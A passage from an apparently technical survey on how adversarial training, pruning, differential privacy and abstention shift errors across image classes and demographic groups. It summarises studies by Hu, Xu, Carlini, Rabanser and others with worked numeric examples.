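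The example with weak features produces the same sequence. Against an attacker with a limit of 1, the ordinary classifier has a robust error of 75% on the wide class. Training with a limit of 0.6 lowers this to 30%, but increasing the training limit to 1 raises it to 35%. Adversarial training first removes the fragile features, which helps both classes. After that, a larger limit only moves the threshold, which helps one class and harms the other.

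However, the losses for cats and deer may depend on the attack. Against a stronger attack with 20 steps, the network trained with a limit of 4 was right only 3% of the time on average, so accuracy on its hard classes could not fall much further. The spread between classes still grew with the training limit, but it had to start small because accuracy at the limit of 4 was close to zero on nearly every class. Ma and colleagues also proved, for linear classifiers and two normal distributions, that a larger training limit widens the gap in robust accuracy under certain conditions. Their version allows classes of unequal size.

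### Spread or similarity

The theory assumes that a class is hard because its examples vary a lot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*DAFA*, 2024) checked this on CIFAR-10 and found no apparent relationship between a class's variance and its robust accuracy, which was lower for classes that were closer, on average, to the other classes. This agrees with Benz and colleagues' explanation that cats are hard because they look like dogs.

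The correlation alone is weak evidence, since it covers only ten classes and the distances come from the trained network's own representation of the images. A network that cannot distinguish cats from dogs will place them close together, so low accuracy could cause the short distance rather than result from it.

Two further experiments avoid much of this problem by changing the other classes. Lee and colleagues adversarially trained one network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second, although the cat photographs were the same. They also trained networks to separate birds from one other class at a time. Birds did worst against deer, better against horses and best against trucks, and the accuracy gap between the two classes narrowed in the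 same order.

Similarity between classes fits within the argument about the boundary, because distance matters in the two-class theory too. Lee and colleagues proved that both the wide class's error and the gap between the classes shrink as the centres move apart. In the one-feature example, adversarial training widens the gap in standard error from 7 points to 18 when the means are 2 and −2, but only from 1.6 points to 4.4 when the means are 3 and −3 and the perturbation is the same. However, in this theory one class does worse than the other only if the classes differ in some way besides their position. Two equally common classes with the same spread would have equal errors at any distance, so closeness can explain why cats and dogs are both hard to classify, but not why cats lose more accuracy than dogs.

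## From hard classes to minority groups in adversarial training

Adversarial training reduced accuracy more for cats than for cars, even though CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of photographs of each. The result applies to a small ethnic group only if that group's examples vary more, resemble examples with other labels more closely, or lie nearer the decision boundary. Having a small share of the data might also lower a group's accuracy by itself.

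Demographic groups also differ from classes in that they usually contain several labels. Every cat has the same correct label, so a boundary that moves into the cat class can only add errors on cats. But if a model starts to diagnose a disease less readily, then in every group it misses more sick people and raises fewer false alarms among healthy ones. Whether a group loses accuracy depends on how many of its members are sick and how many lie near the boundary.

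### When one class is rare

In *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied linear classifiers on two normally distributed classes that can differ in size but have the same spread. They split the effect of adversarial training into two parts. First, the classifier relies less on non-robust features, which usually lowers standard accuracy on both classes, even when they are equal in size. Second, if one class is rarer, the decision boundary moves further into it.

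A single feature is enough to show the effect of rarity. Suppose the majority class has a mean of −2, the minority class has a mean of 2, both have a standard deviation of 1, and there are nine majority examples for each minority one. The threshold with the lowest average error lies to the minority's side of the midpoint by this amount:

shift = variance × ln(majority examples per minority example) / distance between the means

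Without an attacker, the distance is 4 and the shift is 0.55. An attacker who can move every example by up to 1 effectively reduces the distance to 2, which doubles the shift to 1.10. The shift grows because guessing the common class helps more when the classes are harder to tell apart.

| Training | Standard error, minority | Standard error, majority | Robust error, minority | Robust error, majority |
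|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.3% | 0.5% | 33% | 6% |
| Adversarial | 18.4% | 0.1% | 54% | 2% |

If the classes were equal in size, the threshold would stay at zero and neither class's error would change. Hu and colleagues proved that imbalance always widens the gap in standard accuracy in this setting, and that greater imbalance widens it more as long as the minority's error stays below 50%. Their example has 4 robust features, 48 weak ones and about seven majority examples for each minority example. Adversarial training there raises the minority's error from under 0.1% to 50% and leaves the majority's below 0.1%.

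The result can reverse when extreme examples are common. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails than the normal distribution. In this case, adversarial training narrows the gap if the classes are far enough apart. With centres 10 apart, a scale of 1, and the same nine-to-one ratio and attacker, the minority's error falls from 12.7% to 10.8%, while the majority's rises from 4.1% to 4.4%. If the classes are too close together given how rare the minority is, standard and adversarial training both produce a classifier that labels everything as the majority class, so adversarial training does not widen the gap.

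The researchers then trained classifiers on pairs of classes, after removing examples from one class until the other outnumbered it 10 to 1. For most datasets, they used a strong attack that could move an image by a quarter to a half of the distance between the two classes' averages. The table shows how much adversarial training widened the gap in standard accuracy across six versions of the attack.

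| Data | Classes | Added gap at 10 to 1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Two normal distributions | 27 to 100 |
| MNIST | "1" and "7" | 2 to 8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | T-shirts and trousers | 2 to 7 |
| ImageNet | Cars and edible fruit | 14 to 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cats and dogs | About 0 |

The ImageNet result is the most informative, because it comes from a ResNet-18 trained on photographs and the gap grew steadily with the imbalance. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence against the pattern, because the ordinary two-layer network already got almost every minority image wrong and adversarial training could hardly lower its accuracy further. Hu and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails, since about half of the cat and dog images lie far from their class average, compared with about 15% of the digits. But a deeper ordinary network got 23% of the minority images right, so the small size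 of the two-layer network was probably part of the reason.

These experiments show that a class can lose accuracy because it is rare, even if it is not especially hard. This finding applies directly to a rare disease, but it applies to an ethnic minority only if the rare label is more common in that group than in others, or if the model needs separate features to recognize the label in that group.

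Hu and colleagues also report a gap and an incorrect inequality in one of the proofs by Ma and colleagues. The experiments on perturbation size do not depend on that proof, but they used only balanced classes. Raising the perturbation limit in training from 4 to 16 increased the variance in robust accuracy between classes from 0.012 to 0.039 in a ResNet-50, but only from 0.023 to 0.027 in a wider network. Relative to average accuracy, the spread between classes grew in the ResNet-50, shrank slightly in a ResNet-18 and hardly changed in the wider network.

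### Distance to the boundary by race, gender and age

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) tested whether images of some demographic groups lie closer to the decision boundary than others. They trained networks to estimate age from faces, using five age bands in UTKFace and eight in Adience, another photo dataset. For each group, they calculated the share of images that the network labelled correctly and that lay more than a given distance from the boundary. They averaged this share over all distances and compared the result with the average for everyone else.

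Nobody can calculate these distances exactly for a deep network. The researchers used two attacks to find upper limits, since a successful attack proves the boundary is no further away than the altered image. They calculated lower limits with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of an image. The two attacks agreed on whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 94% of 755 comparisons. Smoothing agreed with them in about three-quarters of the comparisons on UTKFace.

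In every network trained on UTKFace, predictions were less robust for people labelled Black than for others, and more robust for people labelled Asian. Both groups are minorities in the dataset, so a small share of the data did not by itself put a group near the decision boundary. Gender made little difference to robustness in Adience.

Differences in accuracy and age could explain part of the result. The measure counts a misclassified image as having no robustness, so a group with lower accuracy scores lower even if its correctly classified images are just as far from the decision boundary. The networks were only 66–71% accurate on UTKFace, so accuracy could differ considerably between groups. Faces aged 0 to 15 were the most robust and those aged 40 to 60 among the least, so a racial group with more children in the photographs would look more robust even if race had no effect.

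Nanda and colleagues used only ordinary training, so their results suggest which groups adversarial training might harm but do not measure that harm. Hu and colleagues used adversarial training, as did Ma and colleagues, but both teams compared label classes rather than demographic groups. The claim that adversarial training reduces accuracy more for demographic minorities is therefore an inference from these separate findings.

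### Repairs that target weak classes

Along with their analysis of adversarial training, Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning, which corrects weak classes during further training:

1. Start from an adversarially trained network and measure each class's standard error and boundary error on held-out images.
2. If a class's standard error is more than 5 points above the average, give its unaltered images more weight in the loss.
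3. If its boundary error is too high, give that error more weight, allow larger changes to the class's training images, or do both.
4. Train the network further and repeat.

When the researchers put more weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell, but the standard error for deer rose. Allowing larger changes to deer images lowered the boundary error without raising the standard error. The researchers raised the limit on changes only for the weak class, whereas Ma and colleagues raised it for every class, which made results worse for cats and deer.

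Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, changed the attacks instead. They found that images from some classes take fewer attack steps to misclassify, and that attacks push images into some classes much more often than into others. Their method stops each attack at the decision boundary and trains on two versions of the image: the last one the network labels correctly and the first one it gets wrong. A penalty also pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all labels on these images, so that most errors don't fall into a single class.

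The table compares the repairs on CIFAR-10. TRADES is an established form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions on original and altered images.

| Experiment | Training | Standard error, average | Standard error, worst class | Robust error, average | Robust error, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Adversarial | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
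| | Fair Robust Learning | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Adversarial | 13.4% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 81.2% |
| | TRADES | 15.8% | 36.3% | 47.4% | 73.8% |
| | Fair Robust Learning | 14.8% | 26.9% | 53.6% | 80.6% |
| | Balance adversarial training | 12.9% | 25.9% | 44.5% | 70.3% |

In the original experiment, Fair Robust Learning cut the worst class's standard error by 7 points but raised the average standard error by 1.5 points. The other nine classes must therefore have lost at least 2.4 points of standard accuracy on average. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the method lowered both the average and the worst standard error, so improving the weakest class does not always require losing accuracy on stronger ones.

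The gain in robustness was much less reliable. Fair Robust Learning lowered the worst class's robust error by 13 points in its developers' experiment. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment, the reduction was less than 1 point, or 5 points with a looser limit on class differences. Balance adversarial training did better on all four measures, but much of its robustness advantage over plain adversarial training comes from TRADES, the method it builds on. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the worst class's robust error only from 98% to 94%, a difference of four test photographs.

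Sun and colleagues also tested whether strong classes reduce accuracy on weak ones. When they removed cars, frogs, ships and trucks from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the worst class's robust error hardly changed, at 80.5%. When they removed birds, cats, deer and dogs instead, it fell to 49%. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that cats are vulnerable because of the other animals. Backgrounds also seemed to cause some errors, as when the network mistook a bird against a blue sky for a plane. In those cases the vulnerable group is defined by both label and background, so a fix that treats all birds alike may not help it.

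Later methods focus more directly on the weakest class. Shah and colleagues list several, including one by Li and Liu (2023) that optimizes the worst class's robustness. Others use distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the least favourable mix of classes within set limits. Suppose two equally common classes have losses of 1 and 3, and the mix may shift by up to 20 percentage points. The weaker class's weight then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and training minimizes 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 instead of the ordinary average of 2.

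In the two-class example with unequal spread, giving full priority to the weakest class raises the average robust error. Adversarial training left the wide class with a robust error of 35% and the narrow class with 11%, an average of 23%. Minimizing the larger of the two errors gives both classes 25%, which is 10 points better for the wide class and 14 points worse for the narrow one. The threshold ends up at −0.33, almost exactly where ordinary training had put it.

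Jin and colleagues (2025) penalize the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix, a table of how often attacked images from each class receive each label. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If there are only two classes and the table leaves out correct predictions, the norm equals the larger of the two error rates, so reducing it helps the less accurate class. With more classes, the norm also grows when many classes' errors fall on the same wrong label.

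Unlike similar repairs for demographic groups, these methods need no extra labels, because every training image already has a class label.

### Measuring robustness class by class

A developer who only wants to check a finished model can use GF-Score, the method with which Shah and colleagues compared robust networks. It gives each image this score:

√(π/2) × (probability of the correct label − probability of the runner-up)

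The score is zero if the prediction is wrong. Otherwise, it is a lower limit on the straight-line distance an attacker must move the image to change the prediction. Averaging the scores within each class shows which classes have the least protection, without running any attacks. The method also reports the weakest class's score, the gap between the strongest and weakest classes, the Gini coefficient, and the average score minus a penalty for the gap.

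Higher-scoring models had wider gaps between CIFAR-10 classes, but their weak classes had not lost protection. In the model with the highest average, the lowest-scoring class, cats, scored 0.335, which was higher than any class in the five models with the lowest averages. On ImageNet, two of five models had a class that scored 0.000, but with 1,000 classes and only 50 test images in each, some extreme scores would occur by chance.

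Comparisons between models also depend on how confident each model is. Two networks can resist attacks about equally well and still get very different scores if one assigns higher probabilities to its answers. Average scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.09 to 0.53 before correction, and from 0.17 to 0.34 after Shah and colleagues rescaled the models' confidence. The corrected scores also matched the benchmark's ranking by robust accuracy more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87 instead of 0.66. The published scores for individual classes are uncorrected, so differences in confidence may explain part of the apparent link between robustness and inequality.

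## Whether the four techniques fail on the same examples, and what happens when they are combined

Pruning, private training, abstention and adversarial training each seem to do the most damage to unusual examples, or to examples the model only just gets right, so one cause might explain all four effects. Tran and colleagues noted that the groups near the decision boundary, which pruning affects most, are also more sensitive to adversarial attacks, and suggested studying the connection.

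The idea that atypical examples near the decision boundary explain all four effects can be tested. If it is right, ranking examples by how much each technique harms them should produce similar lists, and using two techniques together should harm the same groups as using either one alone.

### Five rankings of the same images

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) came close to testing the first prediction in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They used five methods to rank the images in MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) from most typical to most unusual.

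| Ranking | An image counts as typical if |
|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | An attacker must change it a lot to change the model's prediction |
| Retraining | The model's output for it hardly changes after further training on other images |
| Agreement | Models of various sizes, trained on different parts of the data, give it similar probabilities |
| Confidence | These models are confident about it on average |
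| Private training | Models classify it correctly even under strict privacy |

The five rankings correlated strongly on all four datasets. Agreement and confidence matched most closely, as expected, since they measure very similar things. Adversarial distance matched the retraining ranking very closely on the three smaller datasets. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both depend on how far an image is from the decision boundary, since an attack moves the image and retraining moves the boundary. On ImageNet, adversarial distance matched agreement and confidence best.

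The researchers also asked 400 online workers to pick the most or least representative of nine images from one class. The workers' choices tended to match each ranking, so the rankings seem to capture how typical an image looks.

These results favour a common cause, but the rankings measure harm only indirectly. Adversarial distance measures how easily an attacker could fool an ordinary model, not how much adversarial training would reduce accuracy. Confidence determines which predictions a selective classifier withholds, but not whether those predictions are correct. The private ranking comes closest to measuring harm, but an image that ordinary models also misclassify will rank as unusual even though differential privacy did not cause the error. None of the rankings involves pruning, but Iofinova and colleagues found that pruning mostly changes uncertain predictions, which suggests that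 a pruning ranking would resemble the confidence ranking.

Two rankings can also be strongly correlated while disagreeing completely about a small group. If they put 99% of images in the same order, but one ranks the remaining 1% first and the other ranks them last, their rank correlation would still be 0.94.

### Images on which the rankings disagree

Carlini and colleagues found several such groups. In one, models were extremely confident about MNIST images of "1", but an attacker could easily turn the images into other digits. A confidence threshold would keep these predictions, even though the images lie close to the decision boundary.

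The researchers then searched for images that ranked in the least typical quarter under private training but in the more typical half by the other measures. In MNIST, the search found all the training images of a "1" drawn with serifs. Private models fail on these digits because there are so few of them, even though ordinary models classify them well and they are not especially close to the decision boundary.

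A third group contains images that the models classified alike and with high confidence, but that ranked in the less typical half by both boundary distance and private training. In Fashion-MNIST, these included images labeled as shirts that looked like dresses or shorts. Carlini and colleagues call them memorized exceptions, because models could become so confident about them only by memorizing them. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, about 10% of the 5,000 images closest to the boundary were memorized exceptions. Many were ambiguous or mislabeled, so a private model may be no worse for predicting something other than their labels.

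Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, an interactive article from 2022, illustrates the effect of rarity with a controlled experiment. Simple models learned to tell "1" from "7" while some of the training digits were rotated by 90 degrees. Rotated digits are not inherently harder to recognize, but models trained without them did no better than chance on them. When 5% of the training digits were rotated, only models with plenty of data and weak privacy classified the rotated ones accurately. With 10% or 20%, models could do well on both kinds of digit under stricter privacy without more data.

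The common cause could instead be memorization. In *SoK*, a survey of how protecting a model against one risk affects others, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjecture that overfitting and memorization underlie these side effects. Some evidence links memorization to pruning as well as to privacy. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing attention heads (components that let a language model relate words to each other) reduced the number of training passages the model could reproduce word for word, even though the researchers had chosen heads that a task did not need, and the chosen heads differed from task to task. But the experiment did not measure errors by group, and memorization cannot explain the harm from abstention.

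### Confident errors far from the boundary

Spurious correlations are the most important exception to the boundary account. When a shortcut such as the chest tube makes a model confidently wrong about a patient, that patient lies far from the decision boundary, on the wrong side.

Tran and colleagues' bound on curvature includes closeness to the boundary and error as separate quantities. The table shows both for three predictions by a two-label model, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label.

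| Prediction | p | Closeness to boundary, p(1 − p) | Error, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Barely right | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Pruning cannot reduce accuracy on an example the model already gets confidently wrong. The bound still allows the loss on that example to rise a lot, because the prediction is far from the true label, even though the example looks as safe as a confident correct answer if judged only by its distance from the decision boundary. Selective classification harms the group in a different way, by keeping the confident error instead of abstaining.

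The rankings by Carlini and colleagues would differ on such a patient. Adversarial distance and confidence do not depend on the correct label, so a confidently misdiagnosed patient outside the training set would count as typical under both. The same patient would count as unusual in the private ranking if no model made the right diagnosis.

Closeness to the boundary also does not determine whether a group gains or loses accuracy. In the earlier example of three untreated patients, pruning or privacy noise would most easily change the two predictions made with 73% confidence, but one change would correct an error and the other would create one.

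Experiments on blond hair in CelebA show how the techniques can affect the same group differently. In the study by Jones and colleagues, abstention lowered accuracy for the worst-performing group, usually blond men. In the 2020 study by Hooker and colleagues, pruning lowered accuracy by fewer percentage points for blond men than for blond women. One reason may be that the unpruned network already misclassified most blond men, so it had fewer correct predictions to lose. Blond men lost about 14% of their correct predictions after pruning, compared with 10% for blond women. The two studies also trained their networks differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

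### Weaker privacy for less accurate groups

Groups with low accuracy under private training may also get less privacy from it. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) calculates a separate epsilon for each training example. The usual calculation assumes every example's gradient reaches the clipping limit at every step, but many gradients are shorter. If the limit is 1 and an example's gradient has a length of 0.2, the noise hides that example as well as noise five times as large would hide one with a gradient of length 1.

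The researchers recorded gradient lengths during training and used them to calculate a separate epsilon for each example. On CIFAR-10, these epsilons ranged from 1.0 to the stated maximum of 7.8, which about 35% of examples reached. On MNIST, an easier task, only about 3% reached the maximum. Examples with a higher final loss had weaker privacy, and the correlation between epsilon and the logarithm of the loss was above 0.9 on every dataset.

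The same pattern appeared between groups. On CIFAR-10, cats had the lowest accuracy and cars the highest, and the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats than for cars. Adversarial training also reduced standard accuracy most for cats and protected cars the most. However, ordinary networks also tend to do worst on cats and best on cars, so the agreement may reflect only how hard each class is.

When the network predicted gender from UTKFace photographs, accuracy was lowest for people labelled Asian and highest for people labelled Indian, and the average epsilon was 35% higher for the Asian group than for the Indian group. These were the two smallest of the four groups, with about 2,000 and 2,800 photographs, compared with about 7,000 of people labelled White. A small share of the data therefore did not by itself lead to low accuracy or weak privacy.

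Everyone in these experiments still received at least the promised level of privacy. Yu and colleagues compared groups within private models, without comparing those models to ordinary ones, so their results do not show how much accuracy each group lost to privacy. But attacks that try to detect whether an example was in the training data confirmed that the differences in epsilon reflect real differences in risk.

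This complicates attempts to help weak groups. Yu and colleagues warn that giving their examples more weight would weaken their privacy further. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), fairness methods can make a model memorize under-represented people more strongly, which exposes them to attack, but can also reduce differences between groups in ways that protect against standard attacks. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) lists as an open question how common fairness methods affect each subgroup's privacy, and how this effect interacts with differential privacy.

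### What a shared cause predicts for combinations

If two techniques harmed exactly the same examples, the errors from each would not necessarily add up when the techniques were combined. Suppose a model is right about 100 people in a minority group, and each technique alone makes it wrong about 10 of them. Combining the techniques might cause only 10 errors if both affect the same 10 people, or 20 if they affect different people.

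The total could also be higher than 20. Suppose a correct prediction has a margin of 0.3, and two techniques each lower the margin by 0.2. Neither technique alone changes the prediction, but together they do. The accuracy a group loses when techniques are combined therefore has to be measured directly.

### Abstention in private models

*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether letting a private model abstain can recover the accuracy lost to privacy, using six abstention methods on four image datasets. The table gives the coverage at which a private model matched the accuracy of a non-private model that never abstained. The first figure in each cell is for a threshold on confidence. The second is for a method that saves copies of the model during training and abstains when their predictions often differ from the final model's.

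| Dataset | ε = 7 | ε = 3 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83% / 86% | 80% / 84% | 65% / 73% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 74% / 78% | 67% / 72% | 49% / 59% |
| Traffic signs | 90% / 93% | 71% / 83% | 13% / 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 29% / 26% | 14% / 20% | 0% / 4% |

Like averaging weights during training, comparing saved copies doesn't increase epsilon. Training five separate models to compare uses more of the privacy budget, so each model must have an epsilon less than half as large to keep the overall epsilon the same. Under differential privacy, this method usually did worse than comparing saved copies.

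Private models make more mistakes, so their accuracy after abstention would be lower even if their confidence were just as informative. To separate the two problems, Rabanser and colleagues compared each model with perfect abstention, which would withhold every wrong prediction before any correct one. If a model has an accuracy of a without abstention, perfect abstention at coverage c gives:

accuracy = 1 if c is at most a, and a/c otherwise

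Ideally, a model that is 60% accurate would abstain on its errors first, giving 100% accuracy up to 60% coverage and 75% accuracy at 80% coverage. The score is the average shortfall from this ideal over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. When models abstained below a confidence threshold, the score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.019 without privacy to 0.105 at an epsilon of 7 and 0.205 at an epsilon of 1. It also rose on the other three datasets, and the researchers conclude that privacy makes abstention itself less effective.

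However, the score does not fully remove the effect of accuracy. A model with accuracy a that abstains at random has a score of −a ln a, which is 0.05 at 95% accuracy but 0.31 at 60%. Part of the increase on CIFAR-10 therefore probably comes from lower accuracy.

A small artificial example gives clearer evidence that differential privacy can also make minority errors harder for selective classification to catch. The training data contained 1,000 points from a majority class and a single distant point from a minority class. An ordinary classifier got the minority point right. Private classifiers with epsilons of 7, 3 and 1 all got it wrong, and their confidence in the wrong answer grew as epsilon fell and privacy became stricter. A confidence threshold would therefore be least likely to catch the error when privacy was strongest.

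This case also weakens the idea that some examples are inherently "near the boundary". Private training moved the boundary away from the minority point, leaving the point deep in the majority's region. The point was still unusual, but the model now misclassified it confidently.

The main results are averages over whole datasets, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully investigate fairness beyond class imbalance. The coverage figures therefore do not show which demographic groups would lose predictions or receive confident but wrong ones.

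### Private training with group DRO, and combinations of defences

*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) measured fairness between groups and found that the effect of private training depended on what the model was trained to minimize. Adding privacy made results less fair when the model minimized average loss, but fairer on four of five datasets when it minimized the worst-off group's loss with group DRO. The researchers suggest that privacy noise acts as regularization, which discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. That would fit Sagawa and colleagues' earlier finding that group DRO needs strong regularization to work in large networks. Because group DRO is a remedy for group disparities and not one of the four techniques, the study does not show what happens when a developer combines private training with pruning or adversarial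 training.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, studied a wider range of combinations. They call a combination effective if each defence still does its job, and they predict a conflict when a later defence overwrites an earlier one's changes or removes something the earlier one relies on. For example, some companies mark a model as theirs by training it to respond to a hidden pattern, and adversarial training can erase that response. The predictions had a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 combinations that the researchers tested themselves.

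These tests included pruning after adversarial training and pruning after private training. The pruning was meant to remove parts of the network that respond to an attacker's hidden pattern, not to save memory. On UTKFace, where the model predicted whether a person was under 30, pruning alone lowered overall accuracy from 80% to 65%. Adversarial training alone lowered it to 73%, and private training alone to 74%.

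Duddu and colleagues measured group differences in only one way, by comparing how often the model gave a particular prediction to men and to women with the same true label. They used this measure to judge a fairness penalty, which cut the difference from 28 points to 11. When they combined pruning with adversarial or private training, they measured only overall accuracy and whether each defence still worked, so those tests cannot show whether the accuracy losses for any group add up.

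They left out all ten pairs in which both defences change the training process, including adversarial training with DP-SGD. They cite earlier work in which combining these two made models generalize worse, and other work in which pretraining on public data improved the trade-off.
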